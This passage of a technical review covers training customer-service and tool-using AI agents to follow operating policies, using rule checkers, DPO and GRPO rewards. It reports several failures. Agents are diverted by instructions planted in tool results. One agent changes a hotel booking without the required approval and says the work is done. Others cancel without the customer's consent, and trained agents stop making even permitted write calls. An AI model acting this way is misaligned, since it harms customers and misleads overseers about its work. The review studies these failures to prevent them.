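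*NOMOS* accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy the confirmation rule by claiming that the customer agreed. It also counts each "yes" as confirmation for only one write call.

Labels can come from a program or, as the main alternative, from a language-model judge. *AgentPolicyForge* compares the two for training its separate guard model. With labels from a program, the guard missed a violation in 11.4% of the episodes that contained one and wrongly blocked a call in 6.5% of harmless episodes. With labels from a judge, it missed fewer violations (8.2%) but wrongly blocked calls slightly more often (7.5%). Before training, it missed violations in 19.6% of episodes that contained one and wrongly blocked calls in 3.6% of harmless ones. Each training run generated its own examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the labels,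 but it shows that a program can supply usable ones.

### Policy-Verified Self-Training

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) is the most thorough test of such labels on an agent. It uses the checkers from *NOMOS*, work that Yu also led, to sort an agent's own rollouts into good and bad examples. The main experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants text in tool results to divert an agent from the user's request to some other goal. They cover three of its simulated settings: a bank, a travel service and an office workspace. AgentDojo has no operating policies, so Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each setting. The bank's checker, for example, allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who already appear in the account history.

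Each trajectory τ receives a score:

$$r(\tau) = u(\tau) - \lambda\, v(\tau)$$

Here u is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 otherwise, v is the number of tool calls the checker would have denied, and λ is the penalty for each one. An agent that pays the right bill but also makes one forbidden transfer scores 1 − λ. Yu doesn't train on this score directly, so λ never needs a value. A trajectory counts as a good example if u = 1 and v = 0. For the same task, a trajectory without violations is preferable to one with violations.

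The agent, Qwen3-8B, attempted each training task four times with each planted instruction and also worked on the tasks without them, producing 2,351 trajectories. Yu set aside 30% of the users' tasks for testing. SFT used 158 good trajectories, with at most eight per task. DPO then continued from the resulting model with 113 pairs, each containing a good example as the preferred trajectory and a rejected attempt at the same task that broke a rule. The rejected trajectory was cut off immediately after the turn with the first forbidden call, so the model was not trained against anything that followed. An SFT term on the preferred trajectory helped preserve the good behaviour.

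The table shows results on the held-out tasks with planted instructions and no checker running. The middle column gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the planted goal.

| Training | Runs with a violation | Planted goal achieved | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| SFT on all successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| SFT on successes without violations | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
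| DPO, rejecting failures without violations | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| DPO, rejecting any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| DPO, rejecting runs that achieved the planted goal | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| DPO, rejecting runs with violations | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Filtering the SFT data by rule as well as by success made little difference, because only 71 of the 570 successful training trajectories contained a denied call. The large reduction in violations came from using the checker to select the rejected examples for DPO.

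### Do the violations themselves make the difference?

Yu tested whether DPO helped because the rejected trajectories contained violations, rather than because of the extra training or because any failure makes a useful bad example. The test varied how the rejected trajectories were chosen and kept the preferred trajectories, starting model and training settings the same. The agent committed violations in 31.9% of test runs when none of the rejected trajectories contained one, 20.2% when about 55% did, and 10.3% when all did. The 31.9% rate was slightly higher than after SFT alone. Each figure averages three training runs, and the variation between runs was much smaller than the gaps between the figures. This is good evidence that the agent learned from the violations and not just from the extra training.

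The agent trained against successful planted instructions fits the same trend. About 54% of its rejected trajectories contained a violation, and it broke a rule in 22.0% of test runs. It learned to resist the attacks, almost never carrying out the planted goal, but it still broke rules about twice as often as the agent trained with the checker's labels.

The agent trained on violation-free failures had only 73 pairs instead of 113. The number of pairs doesn't explain its poor result, because violations fell to 6.2% in one training run with a random 73 of the checker's pairs. The mix of settings might explain some of it, since only 6 of the 73 violation-free pairs came from banking, compared with 30 of the checker's 113.

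Yu also cut the rejected trajectories at different points. The checker's examples ended at the forbidden call, while those for the other DPO agents ended at a random turn. A random cut can fall before the violation, in which case training discourages only harmless steps. Yu therefore repeated the training with the checker's examples cut at random. On the 230 test cases that every agent could run without exceeding its context limit, violations rose from 6.1% to 13.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.0 to 17.3 points, and the result rests on a single training run, so the benefit of cutting at the forbidden call is plausible but unproven.

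The evidence for the choice of trajectories is stronger. With random cuts throughout, the agent whose rejected examples included no violations broke rules in 32.6% of those 230 cases. The rate was 20.4% for the agent with violations in about half of its rejected examples and 13.0% for the agent with violations in all of them. The confidence intervals for the differences between the last agent and each of the other two exclude zero.

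All these figures depend on the same checker that labelled the training data. If the checker applies a rule incorrectly, the agent learns the error and the test counts it as correct.

### Choosing the permitted action or avoiding the tool

A falling violation rate doesn't show whether the agent has learned when to use a tool or has stopped using it. Yu examined this with 41 situations in which the agent could call a restricted tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target. The reported percentages correspond to these counts for Qwen3-8B:

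| Agent's next step | Before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Call with the permitted target | 8 | 10 |
| Call with the forbidden target | 23 | 0 |
| Neither call | 10 | 31 |

The agent stopped making forbidden calls, but mostly it made no call at all instead. It made 10 permitted calls, all payments or emails, so it did learn some distinctions. It never booked a hotel or created a calendar event in these tests, even when the rules allowed it. Thirteen of the 41 situations also appeared in the rejected training examples, so the absence of forbidden calls may somewhat overstate how well the agent follows the rules.

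In the travel setting, this avoidance made the agent less useful. In one training run, violations fell from 45.2% to zero, but task success also fell, from 33.3% to 16.7%. Success on travel tasks that required a write call fell from 64.3% to zero because the agent no longer created the calendar events they needed. The average over all three settings does not show this drop because workspace success rose from 34.8% to 46.0%.

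Yu tried to correct the problem by capping each tool's appearances in rejected examples at twice its number of legitimate uses. Overall success rose to 43.9%, but the agent still completed no travel task that needed a write call.

Some legitimate actions were also missing from the good examples because the checker wrongly denied them. In 26 of the 71 successful trajectories with a denied call, that call would have made the change the user had asked for. For instance, the bank's checker denied a payment to an account number printed in a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's runs through the checker before training to find such errors. The published results come from checkers that still had these faults.

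### New tasks, a second model and the checker at run time

The improvement carried over to planted instructions in a different format, where violations fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. The agent had already seen the goals behind those instructions in training, so this doesn't test whether it resists instructions with new goals.

In a harder test, Yu trained the agent only on banking and travel and tested it in the workspace. The violation rate there fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% of an agent trained on all three settings. Much of the drop came from two tools that the workspace shares with travel. The share of runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, but the share with a forbidden file deletion, which requires a tool found only in the workspace, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. This suggests that the agent learned something reusable about acting only on targets the user had named,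 but not how to follow a new operating policy in general.

The method also worked on a second, smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. DPO reduced its violations from 37.3% to 10.2%, while training against violation-free failures left them at 28.6%. Task success fell from 48.6% to 38.0%, a larger drop than on the first model.

A company could keep the checker running after training, though the checker would still have to examine every call. Training reduced the share of runs in which it blocked at least one call from 39.2% for the untrained Qwen3-8B to 8.8% for the trained agent. With the checker running, no planted goal succeeded for either agent, and task success was 32.2% before training and 36.0% after.

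In all these tests, the pressure to break a rule comes from text in tool results. An agent can resist much of it by acting only on what the user asked for. That wouldn't help with Ben, because he is the user and keeps asking for something forbidden.

### The airline agent that stopped making changes

Yu's only experiment in which the agent talked with a customer used the airline tasks from τ²-bench. The SFT examples came mainly from a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, run with a checker. Yu kept only successful runs that broke none of 16 handwritten rules. The table shows results from 60 runs per agent, three on each of 20 tasks, without a checker.

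| Training | Task success | Write calls per run | Write calls that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 3.20 | 88.5% |
| SFT, airline examples | 23.3% | 0.73 | 40.9% |
| SFT, airline and retail examples | 35.0% | 0.75 | 33.3% |
| SFT, airline examples and the agent's own successes | 40.0% | 0.78 | 46.8% |
| DPO after the previous row, rejecting violations | 31.7% | 0 | No write calls |

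Imitating good examples worked fairly well. The untrained agent made about 2.8 forbidden and 0.4 permitted write calls per run. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on both domains, it made about 0.25 forbidden and 0.5 permitted ones, so the calls it stopped making were mostly forbidden ones. But the fine-tuned agents had trained on examples from about half of the 20 test tasks, so their scores may overstate how well they would handle new tasks.

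DPO then produced an agent that made no write calls in any of the 60 runs, so a company could not use it for requests such as cancelling Ana's ticket. It broke none of the rules on write calls. Its success rate was still 10 points above the untrained agent's because many airline tasks require no change to the records.

Yu attributes the failure to the rejected trajectories, which consisted largely of the same kinds of write call that other tasks require. The checker's verdict also added little to the success filter. Of 152 successful runs with the checker active, only one contained a violation, and of 189 without it, 10 did. From the two sets of experiments, Yu draws two conditions under which the checker's labels are most informative:

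- An agent must be able to complete tasks while breaking rules, so that the checker's verdict adds something to the success score.
- Each restricted action must appear in both permitted and forbidden situations, so that the model can learn the condition and not simply avoid the tool.

Meeting the second condition isn't always enough. The agent's travel rollouts included 25 legitimate calendar events, and it still stopped creating them.

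DPO doesn't always have this effect in customer service. Tang built 161 pairs from the τ²-bench runs of a 9-billion-parameter agent by finding the point where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged. The next action from the successful run became the preferred example, even if it was a write call. Tang removed pairs in which the benchmark had marked the rejected action as correct. Average success rose from 66.7% to 71.3% on airline tasks and from 28.9% to 31.9% on retail tasks. Avoidance doesn't easily explain the retail gain, since nearly all those tasks require a change to the records. But Tang trained and tested on the same tasks and didn't count violations, so the agent may have learned those tasks without learning the rules.

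## Can an agent learn the rules from the final state of the records?

DPO needs labelled pairs of trajectories, and labelling them well requires a policy checker. Reinforcement learning can work without these pairs because a developer can reuse a benchmark's end-state check as the reward. In the simplest version, the agent receives a single reward at the end of the conversation, which is 1 if the final state passes the check and 0 if it fails.

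### How GRPO uses a final score

GRPO runs the agent G times on the same task and converts the rewards r₁ to r_G into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four rollouts of Ana's task score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give ±0.87.) Leaving out a limit on the size of each change, training then moves the model's weights θ in the direction

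$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

Here y_{i,t} is the t-th token the agent wrote in rollout i, h_{i,t} is everything before it in the conversation, and N is the number of tokens the agent wrote across all the rollouts. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. The lookup, the question to the customer and the write call all get the same advantage. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that these rewards are hard to learn from because the model has to work out from one late score what it should have done differently.

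If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. A success gets a larger advantage when it is rare. With one success in eight rollouts, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38.

### Successes that skip a step

Suppose in the first rollout the agent asks Ana to confirm, then cancels her ticket and refunds her card. In the second it refuses to cancel, and in the third it cancels but doesn't refund her card. In the fourth it cancels and refunds without asking her. The first and fourth rollouts leave identical records, so both score 1 and have an advantage of +1, and so training reinforces cancelling without consent as strongly as asking first.

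More rollouts don't fix this. If asking and not asking lead to the correct end state equally often, the reward doesn't favor either, and small side effects can determine which becomes more common. Asking takes an extra turn, and a faulty simulated customer may respond by ending the conversation. Skipping the question doesn't lower the reward if the customer would have agreed anyway, which is probably why the retail agent trained by Bao and colleagues so often went ahead without a "yes" from the customer.

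### What an agent earns by always refusing

If 40% of the training tasks call for a refusal and a refusal leaves the database unchanged, an agent that refuses everyone earns an average reward of 0.4. An agent that tries to tell the cases apart, and succeeds on a share a of the requests it should grant and a share b of those it should refuse, earns

$$0.6a + 0.4b$$

This beats always refusing only if a is greater than ⅔(1 − b). A weak agent that gets 20% of the permitted requests and 50% of the forbidden ones right earns 0.32, less than the 0.4 it would earn by always refusing.

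How much reward an agent gets for caution therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If only 10% of tasks called for a refusal, an agent that always refused would average a reward of 0.1, while one that granted every request correctly but never checked eligibility would average 0.9. Training on that mix would do little to teach the agent the rule that separates Ben from Ana.

Task difficulty also matters, because GRPO compares rollouts only within a task. Suppose the agent fails every attempt at the permitted requests but sometimes refuses Ben and sometimes gives in. The permitted requests then produce no update, while Ben's task reinforces refusing. The agent would learn only from tasks that favour refusal, and could end up like the airline agent that stopped making write calls after DPO. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing permitted requests that the agent already completes some of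 the time.

### How ThinkingBox checks the records

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 507 workflows with Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which runs an agent against simulated business systems and a simulated user. The benchmark has about 100 workflows each for a shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consultancy's IT and HR desk. The companies and their records are fictional, but the researchers modelled the workflows on confidential cases from real support work. The operating policies run from 945 to 3,684 words, and the agent can search eight to eleven further documents in each setting.

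Every attempt runs in an isolated session with a fresh copy of the records. Otherwise, a refund left over from one attempt could make the next one fail, and GRPO would be comparing attempts that started from different records.

When the conversation ends, the software compares the whole database with the one correct end state for the task. The run fails if a record has a wrong value, if a required record is missing, or if there is an extra change, such as a duplicate ticket. Some tasks have several checks. Each check c_i gives 1 or 0, and the verdict V is their product:

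$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

One failed check therefore makes the whole reward zero. The verdict depends on the records alone in 477 tasks, while in the other 30 a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's last message. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one of these 30 tasks. A guest wants a quiet room, and the agent must add the request to the booking, mark the support ticket as solved, and tell the guest that the room is subject to availability.

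In many of these workflows, a refusal also changes the records. One insurance customer asks for a copy of her ID card but can't give her policy number or security answer. In a successful run, GPT-5.4 opened a support ticket, set it to "pending" and declined to release the card. Li and colleagues designed the checks so that an agent that changes nothing earns no reward, but an agent that refused every request and filed the right ticket each time could still earn some.

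Checking the records catches failures that aren't visible in the agent's messages. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 80.88% of them, the agent made at least one write call and ended the conversation as if the work were complete. A reward for finishing politely after a write call would have reinforced all of those runs. The database comparison found wrong values in 77.61% of the failures and unintended extra changes in 43.30%.

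The reward is noisy. The simulated user can introduce facts that don't belong to the task, and an agent that acts on them will leave the wrong records. Two language models checked 19,390 of the simulated user's messages and flagged 6.33% for unsupported or contradictory claims. The true rate is probably lower, because human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they read. Server crashes can also give an agent a zero it didn't deserve. OpenEnv's *ThinkingBox*, which documents a version of the benchmark with a standard interface, separates these failures from the agent's own.

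### The hotel booking that needed a manager's approval

A business traveller asks an agent to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. The company's policy requires a manager's approval first, and there is none. Kundu and Milletari (2026), in *ThinkingBox: Catching failures and training agents*, report that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. It also refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller that the work was done.

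They then trained the model for 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, using the verdict on the records as the reward. The trained model left the booking and the payments untouched in all 20 attempts. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean account of Microsoft's post on the training, adds that every record was correct in 19 of the 20, up from 5 before training. In the other attempt, the agent obeyed the prohibition but got another record wrong.

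This rule suits an end-state reward because breaking it always changes the booking. Suppose a training task has the same odds, so that two of eight rollouts follow the rule. Those two each get an advantage of +1.73, and the six violations each get −0.58. Every update then makes the unauthorised change less likely, even though the reward doesn't identify which step was wrong.

### The training set and the gains

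Li and colleagues chose 187 training tasks, none of them among the 507 in the benchmark. To select them, they ran the untrained model several times on each candidate and estimated its chance of success, ρ. With k successes in n runs, the estimate is a probability distribution:

$$\rho \mid k, n \sim \text{Beta}\left(k + \tfrac{1}{2},\; n - k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

They sorted tasks into bands by where most of this distribution lay, and dropped those with an estimated success rate below 8% or of at least 90%. They would drop a task that a model failed in all eight trial runs, for example, but one success would be enough to keep it. This filter removed most tasks on which every rollout would score the same. During training, the software also replaced any group of rollouts that still had identical scores.

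Each step used 18 tasks with eight rollouts apiece, or about 7,200 rollouts over the 50 steps. A different model, GPT-5 Chat, simulated the user. The researchers updated all the agent's weights on 24 H100 processors.

They also trained smaller add-on weights for two other models. One was the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B, which had its own pool of 157 tasks. The table compares its average success with that of Qwen3.8-27B.

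| Setting | 27B, before | 27B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 64.0% | 67.9% | 19.9% | 41.9% |
| Hotel booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 4.7% | 15.4% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Bank IT | 47.9% | 62.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Consultancy IT and HR | 45.7% | 54.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| All tasks | 51.7% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 13.3% |

The larger model improved in every setting, although its gain in the shop is within the margin of error. The smaller model gained 22 points in the shop but almost nothing at the bank and the consultancy, where it had hardly ever succeeded. GRPO's formula predicts this, since an agent that never reaches the correct end state has no success to reinforce. However, the two models' training differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove this explanation.

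The scores combine requests the agent should grant with requests it should refuse, so they don't show whether the trained agent over-refuses. A general reluctance to act probably doesn't explain the gains, because an agent that changes nothing fails every task. But the hotel case is a single task that calls for restraint. A matching task with the approval in place would be a fairer test of whether the model learned the condition.

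It's also unclear how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's post calls the benchmark out-of-distribution, meaning that it covers different domains from the training. But the README in Microsoft's code repository describes the result as transfer to held-out tasks in the same workflow domains, and explicitly says this is not an out-of-distribution claim. The README's narrower claim is safer to rely on, especially since Microsoft has not released the 187 tasks.

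### Why average success and repeatability move apart

Qwen3.8-27B's average success (pass@1) rose by nine points, but the number of tasks it passed on all 20 attempts nearly tripled, from 38 to 107. To show why the two measures can differ so much, the next table gives each model's pass@1 and sorts the 507 tasks by how often the model passed them.

| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 times | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
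|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 51.70% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 60.78% | 107 | 339 | 61 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra passes most tasks either every time or never, while Kimi-K3 can do nearly every task but is unreliable at most of them. A company could let Astra work alone on the 231 tasks it passes every time and send the rest to people, if it could tell them apart in advance. Kimi-K3 would need supervision on almost every task. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 averages 67.16% and passes 241 tasks every time, the same number as Opus 5.

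Most of the gain in repeatability comes from removing the last occasional failures. If a model's success rate on a task is p, the task contributes p to the average but p²⁰ to pass^20. Raising p from 50% to 90% adds 40 points to that task's average but only 12 to its pass^20. Raising it from 90% to 100% adds 10 points to the average and 88 to pass^20.

Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 falls from 66.50% at pass@1 to 47.53% at pass^20, and Kimi-K3 from 57.37% to 17.60%. The two pass^20 figures aren't quite comparable, because Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task that a model passed 19 times out of 20 still contributes 36%. Kimi-K3's figure includes such partial credit, and it passed only 13.41% of tasks all 20 times. Opus 5 passed 241 tasks all 20 times, which is also 47.53%. Counting only tasks passed all 20 times, the gap between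 the two models is therefore larger than the published one.

One possible drawback of training is that the number of tasks Qwen3.8-27B passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. Microsoft's interpretation, according to PyTorchKR, is that the model became more likely to repeat approaches that already worked and lost some that it had rarely used. This fits the method, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model already does in some rollouts. But the decline is small enough to be chance. A task with a true success rate of 5% has a 36% chance of producing no success in 20 attempts, so a few tasks would move in and out of the count even without training.

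The tradeoff looks worthwhile for a company that needs consistent results, but an agent can still pass all 20 attempts without ever asking for confirmation.

### Which rules leave a trace

An end-state reward works well when breaking a prohibition changes the records. In another ThinkingBox task, an insurance customer asks for more time to pay $210. Customers in her tier may have at most two payment arrangements in 12 months, and the agent looks up her history and sees that she has already had two. In one failed run, the agent granted a third anyway. No tool call returned an error, but the extra arrangement was in the database, so the run scored zero.

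An agent can also learn from the reward to look facts up, though only indirectly. If it never checks customers' claims that they booked this morning, it will succeed with Ana but fail with Ben, whose claim is false. If nine in ten such customers are telling the truth, the agent still earns an average reward of 0.9 without the lookup, so it has little to gain from checking. More customers like Ben would increase that gain.

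The same reasoning applies to rules about order and consent. Suppose an insurance agent changes a customer's payment date before verifying her identity. If she is who she says she is, the final records are the same in either order. The reward differs between the two orders only in tasks where the caller is an impostor, because an agent that changes the date first has made a change it shouldn't have.

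To teach an agent to ask for consent, the training set would need customers who sometimes say no. If one in five customers like Ana decided to keep the ticket after hearing the refund amount, an agent that cancelled without asking would fail a fifth of those tasks, and training would favour asking. ThinkingBox has no such customers. Its simulated user is cooperative and keeps the same goal throughout, so an agent can often guess correctly that the answer would be yes.

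Li and colleagues also removed any task whose check depended on the order of tool calls. Microsoft's reason is that such a check can fail an agent that did good work, such as one that read the support ticket before the booking or repeated a lookup after a temporary error. Accepting any sequence of calls that produces the correct records avoids those false failures, but it also passes agents that break a rule about order.

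Rules about disclosure are even harder to learn from the final records, because what an agent tells a customer may not change the database. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the 477 tasks scored on records alone, an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass. They added questions about the final message for tasks where communication was essential, such as those where the agent must not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. If the agent reveals it, later changes to the records cannot undo the disclosure.

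## Does grading each step teach procedure better than grading the outcome?

The final records often can't show whether an agent asked before acting, so a developer who wants to directly reward asking has to grade the conversation. Doing so might also help with credit assignment, the problem of deciding which turns deserve credit or blame for the result.

Suppose an agent takes twenty turns with a customer. It finds the right reservation, asks two sensible questions, and then refunds the wrong card at turn 17. If other rollouts did better, GRPO makes all twenty turns less likely. Zhao and colleagues point out that in a successful rollout, a mistake the agent later repaired gets the same credit as a useful question.

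Over many rollouts these errors should partly cancel out, because good turns appear more often in successful conversations. But they can also add up. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes training in which failed rollouts contain more tool text per turn than successful ones. The total credit for using tools can then become negative, and training penalizes some calls that worked.

### A judge for every turn

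In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) noticed that agents trained on outcomes alone became overconfident and cancelled orders without confirming with the customer. Their method, TARL, has GPT-4.1 read each finished conversation alongside the correct tool calls and score every turn. A correct turn gets 1, a turn with a minor problem gets 0, and a turn with a serious error gets −1. GPT-4.1 can give −1 only once per conversation.

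The method then adds up the points for each conversation. A correct end state earns 10 points, good turns earn up to 5 in total, and a serious error subtracts 5. A perfect conversation scores 15, and a failed one with a serious error scores between −5 and 0. Even when every rollout of a task fails, these totals can distinguish rollouts that nearly succeeded from those that went badly wrong.

The table shows success on τ-bench's retail tasks.

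| Training of Qwen3-8B | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 21.7% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 51.3% | 27.0% |
| GRPO with turn scores | 53.9% | 30.4% |
| GRPO with turn scores and maths problems | 57.4% | 33.9% |

Tan and colleagues report a gain of "over 6%", which is the difference between the second row and the last. It combines the effects of turn scores and of maths problems, which they added to keep the model reflecting on its work. Turn scores alone added 2.6 points, or three of the 115 tasks. Maths problems alone left the test results roughly unchanged, so the two may work best together, but the full gain is only seven tasks.

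This success also provides little evidence on whether crediting the right turn helps, because GRPO applied the summed score to every turn equally. The researchers tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can reward individual tokens. When they attached each score to the end of its own turn, training became unstable and rewards fell below those of ordinary PPO. Summing the same scores worked better. They suspect that exact placement relies too much on the judge identifying the right turn.

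The results don't show whether the agent resumed asking for confirmation. The errors the judge treats as serious are mainly wrong information and wrong tool calls. If Ana wanted her ticket cancelled, cancelling it without her confirmation would match the correct tool calls and might well score 1.

### Fixed rewards for each kind of call

A developer can avoid the judge by giving each kind of turn a fixed reward. Modecrua and colleagues first chose these rewards by intuition for the τ-bench airline tasks. A tool call that exactly matched the answer key earned 1.0, a lookup earned 0.3, and any other write call earned 0.1. An error reduced the reward by 0.1, and a repeated call reduced it by 0.2. Their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded on 58% of τ²-bench airline runs before training, 54% after training with these rewards, and 68% after training with a reward for the outcome alone.

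The reward for lookups had the opposite of its intended effect. Nearly every rollout contained lookups, so the 0.3 reward for each one barely distinguished one rollout from another, and the step rewards gave lookups an average advantage of only +0.05. Training then added the advantage from the outcome, which brought the average to −0.65, so the agent was learning to avoid lookups it needed.

However, this explains little of the 14-point loss. An outcome-only reward also penalises lookups in failed conversations, and Modecrua and colleagues attribute only 5% of the gap to the reversed signs. They attribute 70% to a lower learning rate in the run with step rewards, and 25% to training effort that went into routine turns instead of the decisive ones. So the comparison is weak evidence that step rewards themselves do that much harm.

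Their remedy, Iterative Reward Calibration, sets rewards from data. The researchers sorted the turns of 5,952 rollouts by type and measured how strongly each type correlated with success. Lookups were equally common in successes and failures, so they set the reward for lookups to zero. Write calls outside the answer key occurred almost entirely in failures, so they changed the reward for those calls from 0.1 to −0.1. They then checked whether the resulting advantages pointed in the intended direction, and repeated the process if they didn't.

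They also changed how the rewards combine. For turn k of a conversation with K turns, the new advantage is

$$A_k = \text{GN}\left(\sum_{l=k}^{K-1} 0.9^{\,l-k}\, r_l + 0.9^{\,K-k}\, o\right) + 0.3\,A^{O}$$

Here r_l is the reward for turn l, o is the outcome, and GN compares the result with other rollouts of the same task. A^O is the usual outcome advantage. A reward ten turns later counts for 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its value, so a late failure has less effect on the credit given to an early lookup.

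| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Calibrated step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |

Each score comes from 200 simulated conversations, so the step rewards added about four successes for the smaller model and three for the larger one. The smaller model's results with calibrated rewards ranged from 59.1% to 68.0% across versions and checkpoints, a much wider spread than the gain. The larger model's pass^4 rose more, from 44% to 53%. The test tasks come from a revision of the benchmark used for training, although the researchers describe the training and test tasks as non-overlapping.

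Calibration also gives every lookup a reward of zero, whether or not the lookup is required. Opening Ben's reservation to check when he booked earns the same as searching for an irrelevant flight. Messages to the customer earn zero too, so there is no direct reward for asking permission.

In one of the paper's success stories, a customer uses flattery to get two reservations cancelled, and the trained agent finishes in 28 turns instead of 56 with every scored action correct. In the published excerpt, the agent cancels a reservation immediately after a series of lookups, apparently without asking the customer to confirm. Modecrua and colleagues list the removal of "confirmation steps" as an efficiency gain, but the airline's rules require confirmation before a cancellation.

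### ToolRLA's reward for correct and compliant answers

The reward in *ToolRLA* grades a whole trajectory on several qualities instead of grading its turns. It adds scores for format, correctness, efficiency and regulatory compliance. The correctness score is a product:

$$R_{\text{cor}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{comp}} \times S_{\text{acc}}$$

S_name is 0 if the agent invents a tool and 1 otherwise, S_comp is the share of required tools it called, and S_acc measures whether it filled in their parameters correctly. The three are multiplied, so an agent that calls one of two required tools with correct parameters scores 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An agent that invents a tool scores 0, whereas an equal average of the three parts could still give it two thirds.

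In tests on 500 questions from financial advisers, the agent trained with SFT and GRPO completed 88% of tasks when the parts of the reward were multiplied and 80% when they were added. With a plain success-or-failure reward, it completed 82%, so the detailed reward was no better than the simple one when its parts were added.

A trajectory loses 10 points if a checker finds a compliance violation, such as promising a guaranteed investment return. The other scores add up to at most 3 points, so an answer that earns all 3 but breaks a rule scores −7. This penalty discourages violations, but it can also reward doing little. If four rollouts score 3, 1, 1 and −7, GRPO gives each of the two that scored 1 an advantage of +0.39, mostly because the violation pulls down the group's average.

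The main results come from an assistant used by more than 80 financial advisers over three months. Task completion rose from 62% to 91%, violations fell from 12% to 0.8%, and the share of requests that advisers had to retry by hand fell from 28% to 9%. But the baseline was an older system that passed each request through several separate models, so the improvement reflects a new architecture as well as new training.

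The compliance penalty seems to explain little of the drop in violations. On the 500 questions, the agent trained on success alone broke a rule 6.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the agent trained with the summed reward, which includes the 10-point penalty. The paper credits most of the fall to 0.8% to the later DPO stage, which trained on compliance officers' preferences. The checker combined keyword patterns with a small classifier and missed subtler violations. For example, it accepted an answer telling an adviser that a client who had withdrawn $500,000 "may be losing confidence in the market", a guess with no support in the records.

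The efficiency score may also make agents less likely to follow procedural rules. It deducts marks for each call beyond the shortest correct solution, to discourage what the paper calls "redundant confirmation calls". An agent therefore needs a separate reward for any confirmation its rules require, or the score will penalize that confirmation as redundant.

### Rules written in temporal logic

A program can check procedure directly if someone writes the rules in a precise language. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic, which describes the order of events. G means "at every point", F means "at some later point", and W means "until, if ever". For instance, G(search → F cite) requires the agent to give a citation at some point after every search.

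To apply the invented airline's 24-hour rule, the agent has to read a reservation before cancelling it. In this notation, the requirement is

$$\forall x \in D_{\text{cancelled}}.\;\; \neg\,\text{cancel}(x)\;\;\mathsf{W}\;\;\text{read}(x)$$

The formula requires the agent to read a reservation before canceling it. Ben's case passes if the agent never cancels anything. The formula checks only the order of these steps, so a developer would add a small function, which AgentLTL allows, to check that the record shows a recent booking or insurance.

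The confirmation rule is harder to express because an AgentLTL trace contains only tool calls and their results. Ana's "yes" is a chat message, so the trace omits it. A company could make the agent request confirmation through a tool, or add messages to the trace and have a model decide which replies count as consent.

The compliance score gives partial credit:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{weight of violated constraints}}{\text{total weight}}$$

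Elkoussy and Perez generate the constraints automatically from a correct sequence of calls and sort them into six layers. The table gives each layer's weight and an invented constraint from Ana's task.

| Layer | Weight | Constraint for Ana's task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | 2 | Cancel, because she is eligible |
| 2. Arguments from the request | 1.5 | Look up the reservation number she gave |
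| 3. Whole sequence | 4 | Read, cancel, refund, in that order |
| 4. Order of pairs | 3 | Read before cancelling |
| 5. Number of calls | 3 | Cancel exactly once |
| 6. Exact arguments | 1 | Refund the right amount to the original card |

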